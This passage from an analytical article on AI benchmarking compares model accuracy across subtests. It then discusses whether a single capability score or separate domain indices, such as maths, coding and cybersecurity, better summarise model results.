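| 1.5 Flash | 46% | 31% | 53% |
| 1.5 Pro | 62% | 28% | 55% |
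| 2.5 Flash | 87% | 69% | 53% |
| 2.5 Pro | 90% | 69% | 63% |
| 3.0 Flash | 95% | 92% | 69% |
| 3.1 Pro | 97% | 97% | 80% |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues argue that visual skills have grown more slowly because the models' architecture is biased towards language. They see the results on missing parts of images, a subtest they call anomaly detection, as a sign of a fundamental bottleneck that more data and computing power may not remove.

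The algebra results are poor evidence for such a limit. Several earlier models scored lower on the picture version, but 3.1 Pro solved 38 of the 39 puzzles (97%) in each format. Both scores are so close to the maximum that harder puzzles could still reveal a difference.

Anomaly detection supports the claim better, since accuracy hardly changed over the first three models. But it rose by 27 percentage points over the next three, which doesn't look like a fixed limit. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also suggest another explanation, that the models had too little visual training data. Accuracy scores can't separate the two explanations, because developers can change a model's architecture and its training data at the same time.

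The uneven growth also complicates the plan to re-norm AIQ. The regression behind the odds ratio of 51.92 assumes that 3.1 Pro has the same advantage over 1.5 Flash on every subtest. In the raw scores, the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 44 for algebra in words, 86 for algebra in pictures and only 3.5 for anomaly detection. If the maintainers replaced the saturated vocabulary and memory items with more anomaly detection, the two models would appear much closer. The new items would restore sensitivity, but the overall score would depend more on visual perception.

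### One overall score or several?

The case for a single score is that benchmark results mostly rise and fall together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. These figures somewhat overstate the case because, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises correlations even where current models have different strengths.

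Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted sums of scores that capture most of the variation. One general component accounted for about half of the variation. A second, of borderline significance, corresponded to being strong at agentic tasks but weak at vision and maths, a profile typical of Claude models at the time. Studies disagree on the number of components. *ADELE technical blog* cites one that found a single general factor and another that found three.

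Whether a single score still works when new tests are added depends on why test results correlate. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so a new test should fit the old scale. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Results on a new test of an ability they had neglected would then not fit the scale. Epoch AI sees the Claude profile as slight evidence for the contingent view.

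Mixing skills within each item can hide this problem. Patel and colleagues found that a model's ability in one GIM category was usually within a few tenths of a log-odds unit of its overall ability. They attribute this to each item requiring several kinds of reasoning. So one score fairly summarizes a model's GIM results, but a buyer can't use it to find a model that is especially strong in one category. In version 5 of Artificial Analysis' index, the overall leader, Claude Opus 5.5, came first on only three of the nine tests, and five other models led the rest.

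Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, the maths index keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the models' capabilities from maths scores alone. A model that scores 160 for maths and 155 overall does as well on maths as a typical model with a general score of 160.

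These indices can reveal specialist models and sudden jumps, but they can't show whether maths has advanced faster than coding over the long run. Suppose maths ability rises twice as fast as general capability. The general fit accounts for the rapid rise in maths scores by making the maths benchmarks' slopes twice as steep, so a one-point rise in general capability still appears as a one-point rise in maths. An independent maths scale would avoid this, but its units would not be comparable with those of a coding scale.

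Separate scales also need much more data. Epoch AI requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in a domain. Ho and colleagues averaged 7.4 scores per model, which would leave fewer than two for each of four domains. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to build a cyber index.

The four-axis index is meant to estimate four skills from existing data, which contain only 6% of the possible scores, or about six per test-taker on average. It predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did. But the data alone did not determine the four skills, and repeated runs produced different sets. To make the runs agree, the team assumed that human experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs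 placed 18 older or small models differently on the agent axis.

The assumption about new releases builds some progress into the estimates, which is awkward for anyone using the index to measure progress. More data would reduce the need for the assumption. The team suggests starting with the old question-answering benchmarks, which evaluators could still run on current models.
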